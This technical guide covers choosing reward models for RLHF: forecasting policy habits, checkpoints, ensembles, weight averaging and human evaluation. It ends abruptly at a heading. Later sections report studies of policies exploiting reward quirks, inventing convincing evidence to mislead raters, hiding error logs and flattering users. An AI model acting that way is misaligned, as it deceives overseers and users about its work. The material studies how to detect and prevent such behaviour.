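The developer samples about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the current policy, scores them with the old and new reward models, and normalises both sets of scores the same way training will. For each response, the developer records a feature, such as length, and the new score minus the old one. The forecast is the covariance between the feature and the score difference within each prompt, averaged over prompts.

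Take one prompt with four responses:

| Length | Distance from mean length (250) | Score difference | Distance from mean difference (0.05) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −150 | −0.2 | −0.25 | 37.5 |
| 200 | −50 | 0 | −0.05 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| 400 | 150 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 37.5 |

The products add up to 80, so the covariance is 80/4 = 20. Because it is positive, the new reward model should lead to longer responses than the old one would. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of the lengths, 112, gives 0.18, which can be compared with the results for other features.

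The forecast comes from a first-order approximation of policy-gradient training, in which one step multiplies the probability of each response by 1 + η × (its score − the average score), where η is the step size. This changes the average of any feature by η times the feature's covariance with the score. The change under the new reward model minus the change under the old one is therefore η times the feature's covariance with the score difference (new minus old). With η = 0.1, one step makes the average response in the example 2 tokens longer under the new reward model than under the old one. The covariance formula is also the selection term of the Price equation in biology, which describes how a trait spreads when it is correlated with having more offspring.

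The forecast only compares two reward models. Even if it predicts longer responses under the new model than under the old one, responses may not get longer than they are today, because the old model might be making them shorter. To predict the change from today, the developer needs the covariance of length with the new score itself. Calculating this covariance for each candidate is also the easiest way to compare many candidates. The covariance of a feature with the difference between two scores equals the difference between its covariances with each score, so the developer needs only one figure per candidate and feature.

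With 200 prompts and 16 responses each, the average correlation between a feature and the score difference has a standard error of about 0.02, so the developer can detect even weak correlations. For GRPO, the developer first has to divide each score by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt, as GRPO does.

### What the 54 runs found

The team tested the forecast by changing how much reward models rewarded four features: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of external resources. They used the small Qwen3 policy, with 1.7 billion parameters, and the gold models from *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. To raise the reward for headers, for example, they retrained the reward model on pairs in which one response was a copy of the other without its headers, and shifted the labels in favour of the original. They made eight altered reward models, each with a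 different combination of increases and decreases. A ninth, retrained but meant to keep the original scores, served as the baseline.

The team started with six policies that had already trained for at least 600 steps with the original reward model. They trained nine copies of each policy for 200 steps, one copy per reward model, for 54 runs in total. They computed every forecast before the first run.

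Two altered reward models, which made summaries more valuable and headers less so, caused responses to become extremely long. By the end, 48% and 30% of their responses hit the length limit. The main analysis excluded these two models under a rule fixed in advance. The other six models, with four features each, gave 24 forecasts, 20 of which had the same sign for all six starting policies. All 20 were correct over steps 160 to 200.

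The team also compared the covariance with a more obvious method, in which a program deletes a feature from a response and records how far the score falls. These score drops, combined with how the features vary together in the policy's responses, give another forecast. It also got all 20 directions right, but it was worse at predicting the size of the changes. For headers, list markers and length together, the covariance explained 82% of the observed change and the deletion method explained 50%.

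Length accounts for most of the difference between the methods. On length alone, the covariance explained 84% and the measured effects of features on the score explained 7%. An altered reward model that valued headers more also gave higher scores to long responses containing headers, and deleting the headers could not reveal this link with length. The effects of deleting features also don't add up. Removing headers and bold text lowered the score by 0.17 standard deviations, removing list markers lowered it by 0.03, and removing all three lowered it by 0.49.

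The 82% partly reflects fitting. Covariance gives the direction and relative size of a change, and the team used the results of the same runs to convert it into an absolute size, with one coefficient per feature. A second test avoided this by keeping the coefficients from the first experiment and replacing the original reward model, trained on 3,000 pairs, with three better ones trained on 20,000 or 80,000 pairs. The forecast got all seven stable directions right and explained 66% of the change, but individual sizes could still be far off. With a Llama-based reward model, the policy added 3.5 times as many headers as forecast.

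The forecast also worked with GRPO, where it predicted all 22 stable directions correctly and explained 75% of the change. It takes very little compute compared with training. The 54 runs took about 770 GPU-hours, or 14 each, while all the sampling, scoring and reward model training in the project took less than 100.

### How far ahead the forecast reaches

Any score can replace length in the calculation. The team used the calculation to forecast changes in the gap between proxy and gold reward, which they call rent, and in the gold reward itself. This forecast is more useful for selection because it doesn't require guessing which habits to check.

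The forecasts worked well early in training. Over steps 20 to 30, the Spearman correlation between the forecast and observed rankings of the six altered reward models was 0.94 for the gap and 0.89 for gold reward. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation for the gap had fallen to −0.77, so the forecast ranking was largely reversed. The forecasts of headers, lists and length were still accurate.

A developer who stopped training after 30 steps would have misranked these reward models in the same way, because the observed ranking at step 25 also had a correlation of −0.77 with the one at step 200.

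With six models, a correlation as strong as −0.77 would arise by chance about one time in ten. But the ranking reversed for all six starting policies, and again with GRPO and when the team gave all the reward models the same spread. These repetitions used the same six altered models, so they show that the reversal is real for these models, but they don't show how often it would happen with others.

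The three real upgrades kept their order. The gap shrank and gold reward rose under all of them, as forecast, and the model trained on 80,000 pairs was the best both early on and at step 200. None of the upgrades made headers less valuable. With the altered models that did, the policy moved furthest from its starting point, and the extra KL divergence largely matched the late growth in the gap. The size of the forecasts may also matter, and a ranking of candidates whose forecasts are all close to zero deserves little trust. The forecast covariances with the gap lay between −0.009 and 0.009 for the altered models, and between −0.065 and −0.033 for the upgrades.

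The incentives can change during training. In a later experiment, the team recomputed the covariance after 400 steps with a reward model that made formatting less valuable. The incentive to remove formatting had doubled under a strong KL penalty, but under a weaker one it had changed sign, so that the reward model now favoured formatting compared with the baseline. The team doesn't know why, but such changes are another reason to repeat the measurements at intermediate checkpoints.

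The forecast is also better at predicting the gap than at predicting quality. The team applied it to 13 changes to the training reward from the earlier paper, such as length penalties and random checks by the gold models, when they already knew the outcomes. The forecast had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking by the gap at step 100 but only 0.40 with the ranking by gold reward. A developer can use it to drop candidates that encourage unwanted habits and to decide which ones to try in a training run, but still needs longer runs to choose between good candidates.

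### Where to stop the policy's training

Every training run produces a series of policy checkpoints, and the developer has to choose one. Comparing two candidate reward models at the same training step can be misleading, because one may move the policy faster than the other. Comparing them at the same KL divergence from the starting policy is fairer.

Checkpoints rarely have the same KL divergence, so Wang, Du and colleagues interpolated between neighbouring ones, using the square root of the divergence. For example, if a run has a gold score of 0.50 at 3.24 nats and 0.62 at 4.84 nats, the estimate at 4 nats is 0.56, because the square root of 4 is halfway between the other two square roots, 1.8 and 2.2. They used this method to test whether policies exploit reward models from their own family more easily. At 4 nats, the average capture index for same-family pairs differed from that for mixed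 pairs by 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.10. However, reward models scored responses from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations higher throughout, so comparing gains is safer than comparing absolute scores.

Comparing policies at equal KL divergence shows which candidate gets more quality out of the same amount of change. The developer should also compare each run's best checkpoint, because that is the policy people would use. A run that is slightly behind at 4 nats may keep improving until 20.

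Gold reward often levels off instead of falling after its peak, which makes the best checkpoint harder to identify. In one of Wang, Du and colleagues' runs, gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat until step 600, while the proxy reward kept rising. The gold models scored the later checkpoints no worse, but nearly all the additional proxy reward came without a matching gain in gold reward. It makes sense to keep the earliest checkpoint whose gold score is not measurably below the best, because further training brings no visible benefit and gives the policy more time to learn undesirable behavior.

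Gold models can miss such habits, so someone should also read responses from across the run. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of what to look for and shows how late it can appear. The paper studies rubric-based training, in which a language model scores each response against written criteria. The researchers added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response contained a chosen quirk, such as praising itself or using certain words. They also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could see when the policy began to exploit the bonus.

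They dated the start of the exploitation by two signs, a growing gap between the two scores and the quirk becoming common among the highest-scoring responses. Each had to cross its own threshold. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most frequent date. Five authors then checked, without knowing the dates, whether the quirk was visible in responses from around that time.

The policy learned to exploit the quirk in six of the eight combinations of task and quirk, starting between steps 68 and 478. A 100-step trial would have caught only two of the six. The quirks it exploited late were those that initially tended to go with bad responses. On a set of instruction-following tasks, certain words appeared slightly more often in successful responses, and the policy began to exploit them at step 116. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful responses, and the policy didn't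 begin to exploit it until step 478.

The late quirk also did the most damage. On a test of instruction following, the policy that learned to praise itself scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for one trained without a bonus and 31.7 before training. But on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares whole responses, it scored 10.5, while the policy trained without a bonus scored 8.5. A developer who chose the checkpoint by Arena-Hard alone could have kept the damaged policy.

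In a real run, nobody knows the quirk in advance. To find one, a developer can take the practical step of saving responses to the same 50 or so prompts at every checkpoint and reading them in random order, without knowing which checkpoint each came from. Wang, Du and colleagues narrowed the search by picking pairs of responses to the same prompt with nearly equal gold scores but very different proxy scores. They had a language model describe how the responses in 228 such pairs differed. The differences included headings, bullet points, closing summaries, lists of resources and disclaimers. Once a reader has spotted a habit, a program or a judge can count how often it appears in all the saved responses, and the developer can go back to a checkpoint from before it spread.

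## When candidates tie

Several candidates often have validation accuracies too close to tell apart. They can still train different policies, because reward models that agree on ordinary responses may disagree on responses from an optimised policy. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this disagreement in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained T5 models with five random seeds, then fine-tuned each model on the same preference data with five more seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size.

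On a Reddit post summarisation task, the 25 largest reward models (3 billion parameters) averaged 71.4% validation accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Each then picked the best of 64 summaries, and the others scored its picks.

| Scored by | Random summary | Best of 64 | Gain | Same top pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model that picked | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 | – |
| Others with the same pretraining seed | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 | 43% |
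| Others with a different pretraining seed | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 | 26% |

About a quarter of the gain disappeared when a reward model with a different pretraining seed did the scoring. The gap remained with larger models. Training a policy against one reward model also reduced agreement among the others, most when the KL penalty was weak.

### What the validation set leaves open

Suppose accurate answers in the preference data usually cite sources and inaccurate ones don't. A reward model that has learned to score accuracy and one that has learned to score citations will get nearly the same validation pairs right. Their scores will diverge only when a policy starts to invent citations. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification. Several reward models fit the data equally well, and which one the developer gets depends on the random seed. More validation pairs of the same kind would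 not help the developer choose between them.

When candidates' measured scores differ only slightly, the better-scoring one may still be the worse choice. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in seed, and the one with the highest validation loss did not overoptimise in best-of-n, while some with lower losses did. In one experiment in *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), the second most accurate reward model gave better best-of-n results than the most accurate one.

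Most developers start from a single public base model, so their tied candidates differ only in fine-tuning. The middle row of the table covers this case, and even there the reward models picked different summaries for more than half of the prompts. Checks on the policy's own responses, such as reward spread and best-of-n trials, may still break the tie. If they don't, the developer can pick a candidate at random, combine the candidates' scores or average their weights.

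### Picking one at random

A random pick costs nothing extra. With five tied candidates, the best one is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the true quality of the resulting policies has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a random pick is on average about 0.6 points worse than the best. Finding the best one would take repeated training runs with every candidate, and a gain of that size is rarely worth the money.

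The developer should report how much the results vary between seeds, since the standard error of a test score doesn't include this variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a language model test with 1,000 items and a sampling error of ±3.4 points, where retraining the model with other seeds moved the score by roughly twice as much. The model was not a reward model, but the same problem arises when a developer compares two reward model recipes using one run of each. *RGDT-Bench* (2026) compares three kinds of reward model built on Qwen3.5-9B, using three independent runs of each.

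The developer can still use the candidates it didn't pick to score the trained policy's responses, as in the table above, and see how much of the proxy gain depends on the seed.

### Combining the scores

An ensemble combines the scores that several reward models, called members, give each response. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores: their mean, their minimum, and their mean minus λ times their variance. Suppose five members score response A at 2.0, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7 and −0.4, and response B at 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9.

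| Rule | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| Minimum | −0.40 | 0.90 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 1.40 − 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.99 | 1.10 − 0.5 × 0.02 = 1.09 |

The mean favours A, while the other two rules favour B. Those two rules are right if the fifth member's score reflects a real flaw in A, but if the score is a mistake, they reject the better response.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules approximate one formula,

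combined score = −β log(average of e^(−score/β)).

This gives the mean when β is very large and the minimum when β is close to zero. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. They suggest using the same β as in the KL penalty, which sets λ, the weight on the variance, to 1/(2β). The variance penalty can then be far too large when one member disagrees sharply. With β at 0.05, λ is 10 and response A gets 1.4 − 8.2 = −6.8, far below any member's score, while the full formula gives −0.32. A variance estimated from five members also has a relative error of about 71%, so it is safer to choose λ by trial.

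The members' scores first need a common zero point. Preference training fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so one member may score every response to a prompt 3 points lower than the others. This offset doesn't change which response has the highest mean, but that member would nearly always supply the minimum, and the variance would be wrong too. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training loss that pushes the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. For reward models that are already trained, a developer can subtract each member's average score on a fixed set of responses to the same prompt. The members' scales should also match, or the member with the widest spread will dominate.

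### How much ensembles help

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five small reward models against a gold model, with 25% of the training labels flipped. In best-of-12,500 sampling, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over the average single member. Taking the mean of the members' scores led to overoptimisation, but taking the minimum or applying a variance penalty did not. The improvement looks more modest on individual prompts, where the ensemble's response beat a single member's about 58% of the time. With larger reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, it won 72% to 74% of the time using the mean and the variance penalty.

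In PPO, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation took a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the policy's quality. Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five, and ensembles of three did worse.

Ensembles help when labels are flipped at random, because each member can learn different mistakes from them. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and found smaller gains from ensembles. The next table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the best of 64 summaries to an ordinary one. When a single ensemble member picked the best summary, it won 85.3% of the time on average.

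| Rule | Members differ in fine-tuning seed | Members differ in pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% |

In this study, the choice of ensemble members mattered more than the rule for combining their scores, and the mean did best. The cautious rules may have looked better in the other study because it optimised much harder, which gives a single faulty member more influence.

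Few developers can pretrain several base models to make an ensemble's members more varied. Using public base models from different families would be cheaper, but PPO results from Malik and colleagues suggest that members from outside the policy's lineage could make training worse. None of these studies tested whether an ensemble avoids that problem.

Running an ensemble also takes more memory and compute. Five reward models with 8 billion parameters take about 80 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter, and each has to score every response. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) reduced both requirements in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* by giving one reward model three output layers, or heads, and using the lowest of their scores. In PPO, this matched the gold score achieved with three separate reward models.

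When Ahmed and colleagues trained each of the three separate models for only one epoch, the ensemble did not prevent overoptimisation. It needed at least three epochs per member, while the version with three heads needed one. Members that start from the same weights may be too similar after one epoch, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation. Three epochs is not a general rule, because the experiment used one dataset and reward models of 1.3 billion parameters. But a developer who chose one-epoch checkpoints to use individually should test them again before combining them.

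Ensemble members that differ only in their heads share nearly all their weights, which limits how much their errors can differ. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which members with separate LoRA weights resisted reward hacking better than those with only separate heads.

### Errors that every member shares

No combination rule can remove an error that all members of an ensemble make. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors. In their dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Three of the five members had the same effect when used alone. On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length, and so did the passages they copied from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the policy learned to write short summaries with few numbers,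 which contain less that could be wrong.

Adding members soon stops helping because their errors are correlated, as can happen with panels of judges. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of members would only halve the error variance compared with a single member. The remaining error is also the part that optimisation can exploit, since a response that every member overrates gets a high score under all three rules.

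### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging combines several reward models into one by averaging their parameters. The result takes no more memory or time to run than a single reward model. Ramé and colleagues call their version WARM, for weight averaged reward models. They fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model, varying the data order, learning rate and dropout rate (the share of the network switched off at random during training). They also started some from different checkpoints of the supervised fine-tuning run.

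Averaging works only if the models are connected, meaning that mixing two models in any proportion gives an accuracy at least as high as mixing their accuracies in the same proportion. If two candidates score 70% and 72%, their average should score at least 71%. The models usually need the same architecture and pretraining. Ramé and colleagues also started every run with the same output layer, which they had first trained with the rest of the model frozen, so that early fine-tuning would not distort what the model had already learned.

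The models must also differ enough to make different errors. Averaging two checkpoints from one run helped less than averaging models from separate runs, because early checkpoints were less accurate and late ones were too similar. Averaging is therefore unlikely to help much when the tied candidates are neighbouring checkpoints.

In a simplified two-layer model, Ramé and colleagues show that averaging weights also suppresses rarely learned features more than averaging scores does. If a run learns a feature with probability p, averaging scores gives the feature a weight of p, while averaging weights gives it p². A feature that 90% of runs learn keeps a weight of 0.81, but one that only 20% learn drops to 0.04, so quirks that a single run has memorised fade. This fits their experiment with 25% of labels flipped, in which averaged weights reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than averaged scores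 did and were more accurate on summaries from new policies. But a feature that every run learns, such as a preference for long answers, keeps its full weight.

A policy trained with an average of six reward models beat one trained with the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. The language model that had labelled the reward models' training data also judged the policies, so the result shows better agreement with that model, not necessarily with people. Averaging ten reward models delayed overoptimisation further, but the best resulting policy was no better, perhaps because the four extra reward models were less accurate.

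Recent work gives reasons to test an average before using it. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes averaging a reward model for images with its own base model to try to restore visual skills lost in fine-tuning. No mixture beat the originals, and on tests of those skills the two models were not connected. This shows that shared pretraining doesn't guarantee a useful average, although averaging tied candidates is a different use. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) cites evidence that long training can make models harder to merge well, because merging discards the difficult examples they have memorised. The extra epochs that helped the ensemble of Ahmed and colleagues could therefore hurt an average.

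For tied runs of one recipe, averaging the weights is still a sensible first step, because it needs no further training and a validation test takes minutes. An ensemble is worth the extra compute when its members have different architectures or when the developer wants to see where their scores differ, which a single averaged model can't show.

### Disagreement as a warning

When the ensemble members' scores for a policy's responses start to diverge, the policy has probably moved to responses whose scores the preference data don't determine. In PPO runs by Coste and colleagues, the variance among members nearly tripled when the policy trained on their mean score. A developer can track this variance at each policy checkpoint and read the responses on which the members disagree most.

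Variance among the ensemble members becomes a weaker signal once it is part of the reward. With flipped labels, it grew about 2.5 times when the policy was trained on the mean score, but only about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. Some of that difference is real protection, but the penalty also trains the policy to find responses that the members agree on, whether or not the members are right. Keeping one or two tied candidates out of the ensemble gives the developer scores that the policy has not trained on.

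Agreement among ensemble members is much weaker evidence because they can share errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* separates each member's error into a shared part and an individual part. Suppose there are five members and each one's error has a total variance of 1. If none of the error is shared, the variance among their scores averages 0.8 and the error of their mean has a variance of 0.2. If 90% of the error variance is shared, the average variance among their scores falls to 0.08, but the variance of the mean's error rises to 0.92.

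The members' scores alone can't reveal the error they all share. If all five give a response 2.0, its true quality may be 2.0, or it may be 0 with a shared error of 2.0. Only an outside measure of quality can distinguish these cases. A single noisy judge is not enough, because its errors look the same as an error shared by the whole ensemble. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* recommends two outside measures with unrelated errors, such as a program that checks answers and a separate judge.

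## Checking the choice with people, and where their judgements fall short

Because models can share errors, a developer should have people compare responses from policies trained with the final two or three candidates before choosing one. These comparisons are closer to the target than any model's score, but they reflect what raters notice and like within a few minutes, which can differ from what benefits them.

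### Designing the comparison

Each vote compares two responses to the same prompt, one from each policy, generated with the settings planned for release. The prompts should be a random sample of recent requests from real users, with private details removed, and should exclude any that the team used for training or selection. If people will use the policy in long conversations or to run software, the sample should include those uses.

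The interface must hide which policy wrote each response and show the two responses in random order. Suppose raters prefer policy B 55% of the time, but in one comparison in ten they pick the response on the left regardless of its content. If B were always on the left, it would win 59.5% of the votes. Random order removes this advantage and gives B 54.5%, which slightly understates its lead. To measure this position bias, a developer can show some pairs in both orders, as *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) did with 15 pairs for each of 25 instructions.

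The instructions should define what counts as better, for example whether a correct but clumsy answer beats a fluent one with a mistake. They should also state whether raters may look things up, and they should allow ties. A one-line reason for each vote takes little time to write and later helps explain a surprising result.

Raters may favour longer answers for their own sake, so length needs separate treatment. One method is to fit a logistic regression that predicts the vote from the difference in length, then use it to estimate the win rate at equal length. Suppose B wins 57% of votes, its answers are always 100 tokens longer, and other data show that 100 extra tokens raise the log-odds of winning by 0.15. B's log-odds are 0.28, and subtracting 0.15 leaves 0.13, which is a win rate of about 53% at equal length. The developer should report both win rates, because some of the extra text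 may be useful and the adjustment removes the credit for it along with the effect of padding.

### How many votes it takes

To distinguish a true win rate p from 50%, with an 80% chance of success and a two-sided test at the 5% level, a developer needs about

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

independent votes. For p = 55% this is (0.98 + 0.418)² / 0.0025, or about 780. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simpler rule for 90% power, 2.63 divided by the square of the margin over 50%.

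| True win rate | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 190 | 260 |

At $1 to $10 a vote, 780 votes cost roughly $800 to $8,000. But finalists are often closer than 55 to 45. In the Chatbot Arena test by Frick and colleagues, the best of nine policies would have beaten the worst about 56% of the time. Adjacent policies in the ranking were 5 or 6 rating points apart on average, and detecting a gap that small would take about 30,000 votes. People can therefore confirm a large difference or catch a bad policy, but using them to rank nearly equal policies is too expensive.

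Many published comparisons have been too small to detect even moderate differences. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a median of 100 texts per human evaluation. With 100 votes, a true win rate of 55% produces a significant result only about one time in seven. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found significance tests in only 24% of 97 human-evaluation experiments from one conference.

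Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the margin, and from it the number of votes needed. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56%, which implies about 730 votes. But the 95% interval for that win rate runs from 42% to 70%, so the true requirement could be under 100 votes or practically unlimited. It is safer to decide in advance on the smallest difference that would change the choice and use that in the formula. The pilot is still useful for finding unclear instructions and estimating how many votes will be ties. Lee's rule counts only votes with a winner, so if a quarter of comparisons are ties, getting 780 such votes takes 1,040 comparisons.

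The votes also have to be independent. Suppose 20 raters cast 39 votes each, and the correlation between any two votes by the same rater is 0.05 because some raters like B's style more than others do. The variance is then 1 + 38 × 0.05 = 2.9 times what it would be with independent votes, so the 780 votes are worth only about 270 independent ones. Using many raters with a few votes each, and one vote per prompt, gives the most information for the money. Concentrating votes on particular types of prompt rarely reduces the number needed. Lee proves that when every type is about equally informative, no allocation does substantially better than sampling the types in proportion to how common they are.

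An inconclusive result doesn't show that two policies are equal. If one policy wins 51% of 780 votes, the 95% interval runs from 47.5% to 54.5%, so either policy could be better.

### Correcting model judgements with a small human sample

A language model can judge 10,000 pairs cheaply, but its win rate may be biased. People are the standard here, but a small sample of their votes is noisy. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the two. People judge a random part of the pairs, the model judges all of them, and the difference between the two on the shared part corrects the model's result on the rest:

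estimate = people's win rate + λ × (model's win rate on the rest − model's win rate on the shared part).

The weight λ sets how much the model's judgements count. The formula gives the human result alone when λ is 0, and the model's result on the large set plus the full correction when λ is 1. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average, no matter how biased the model is.

Suppose people judge 400 pairs and prefer policy B on 54% of them. The model picks B on 61% of the same pairs and on 58% of 10,000 others. Its choices match people's on 68% of the 400 pairs. That rate is realistic, since *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched 68.3% of human votes from Chatbot Arena.

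| Method | Win rate of B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 58.0% | 0.5 points, plus an unknown bias |
| People alone | 54.0% | 2.5 points |
| PPI with λ = 1 | 51.0% | 2.8 points |
| PPI with the best λ, 0.35 | 53.0% | 2.3 points |

The full correction is less precise than the human votes alone because the model disagrees with people so often. With the best weight, which the developer can estimate from the 400 shared pairs, the corrected result is as precise as about 454 human votes alone. When automatic scores are plentiful, the share of human votes saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and automatic results (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*). Here the correlation is 0.35, so the saving is 12%, and 690 votes with the correction would be as precise as 780 without it.

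Results on real votes are similar. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on 16,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons and found that it improved precision as much as adding 20% to 35% more human votes would, depending on the judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. PPI is worth using because the model's judgements cost little, but it doesn't replace a proper human sample.

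Skipping the human sample because the judge agrees well with people is risky. Dorner and colleagues show that with a judge at 68% agreement, the estimated win rate could be off by up to 32 points in either direction if all the judge's errors favoured the same policy. They also had Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on a knowledge test, mark the ten best models on that test, and the resulting ranking was very different from the correct one.

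The correction also fails if the human sample isn't random. If people judge only the short or the interesting pairs, their disagreement with the model on those pairs is a poor guide to their disagreement on the rest. Using earlier votes to choose which pairs people judge requires special methods, such as those in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

A developer who does not yet have human votes on a new policy can estimate the judge's bias from past models. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) does this with 280,737 Chatbot Arena comparisons of 74 models, which both people and a reward model had judged. The method assumes that the judge's errors on the new policy are similar to its errors on the past models. A policy trained against that judge, or against a reward model with similar errors, breaks this assumption.

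### Wrong answers that convince people

PPI can correct a model's judgements only towards the human votes, so it keeps any mistakes that the raters make. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training changes those mistakes on two tasks with known answers. In one, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

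The question-answering policy was trained with PPO in two versions. One used a reward model fitted to human judgements of arguments, and the other used a general reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the programming policy was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

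People then judged whether each policy's answers were correct, with three minutes for a question and ten for a program.

| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judgements that were wrong, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
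| Wrong answers that people approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so nearly all the extra approval was unearned. With the specific reward, people ended up wrong more often than right.

Better study design would not have prevented this. The evaluators had relevant experience, practised first, earned more for correct judgements, saw each question only once and didn't know which policy had written the answer. They spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the original policy's, 558 seconds against 540. But the trained policy invented more convincing evidence and kept its arguments consistent. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own few tests. For one problem, the trained policy's program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The original policy's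 program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first one.

The result for programs is partly built in, because the reward had the same weakness as the evaluators. The general reward model for questions is closer to normal practice, and it led to almost the same rise in approved wrong answers as the task-specific one. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained policies on true correctness instead, the answers improved and the remaining wrong ones misled people far less often. The experiments show that a blind vote can favour a policy that has become no better at its task, but they used 7-billion-parameter models and only two tasks, so they don't show how large the effect is for current models or for people with more time.

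### Raters who see only part of what happened

Giving raters more time doesn't help if the evidence is missing. Policies increasingly act as agents that run commands and edit files, while the rater sees only a log or a closing summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this case using the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages.

Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user if the error is visible and −6 if it is hidden, while skipping the installation is worth 0. If a rater sees no error in the log and thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant hid one and a 50% chance that it skipped the step, the rater will value the outcome at −3 on average. This is higher than the −5 for a visible error, so training on such ratings favours hiding the error. It stops doing so only when the rater thinks the chance of a hidden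 error is greater than five in six.

Raters who suspect that a quiet log means the assistant skipped its work create a different problem, because the assistant can then raise its ratings by printing long logs that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They use the term deceptive inflation for a policy that raises its ratings by making its work look better than it is. They prove that if what raters see depends only on what happened, and the policy they rate best is not truly the best, that policy must do at least one of the two. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons from raters who respond consistently to their own beliefs, which is optimistic for real people.

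In principle, a developer can correct for what raters cannot see. In small simulations, training that accounted for this found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary training did not. But the developer must know what raters believe when they see a given log, and even then the ratings may not determine the true reward. When comparing finalists, it is easier to show raters the complete record, or to have a program check the final state, such as whether the software runs.

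### Agreement that people like

Raters sometimes have all the relevant information and still prefer the worse answer because it agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. The paper also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants rated the sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, but the same answers made them less inclined to act prosocially. Votes, satisfaction scores and counts of returning users would all have favoured the sycophantic model.

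*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if raters tend to prefer answers that accept their premises, the reward model learns to score agreement highly. Optimisation then makes agreement more common whenever agreeable answers are overrepresented among the starting policy's highest-scoring responses. A developer can check for this before training by sampling responses to prompts that contain a false claim and seeing whether the responses that accept the claim score higher. It is worth checking tone in the same way, because when Revel and colleagues rewrote responses to sound more positive, the reward model they studied contradicted the human labels more often.

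### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

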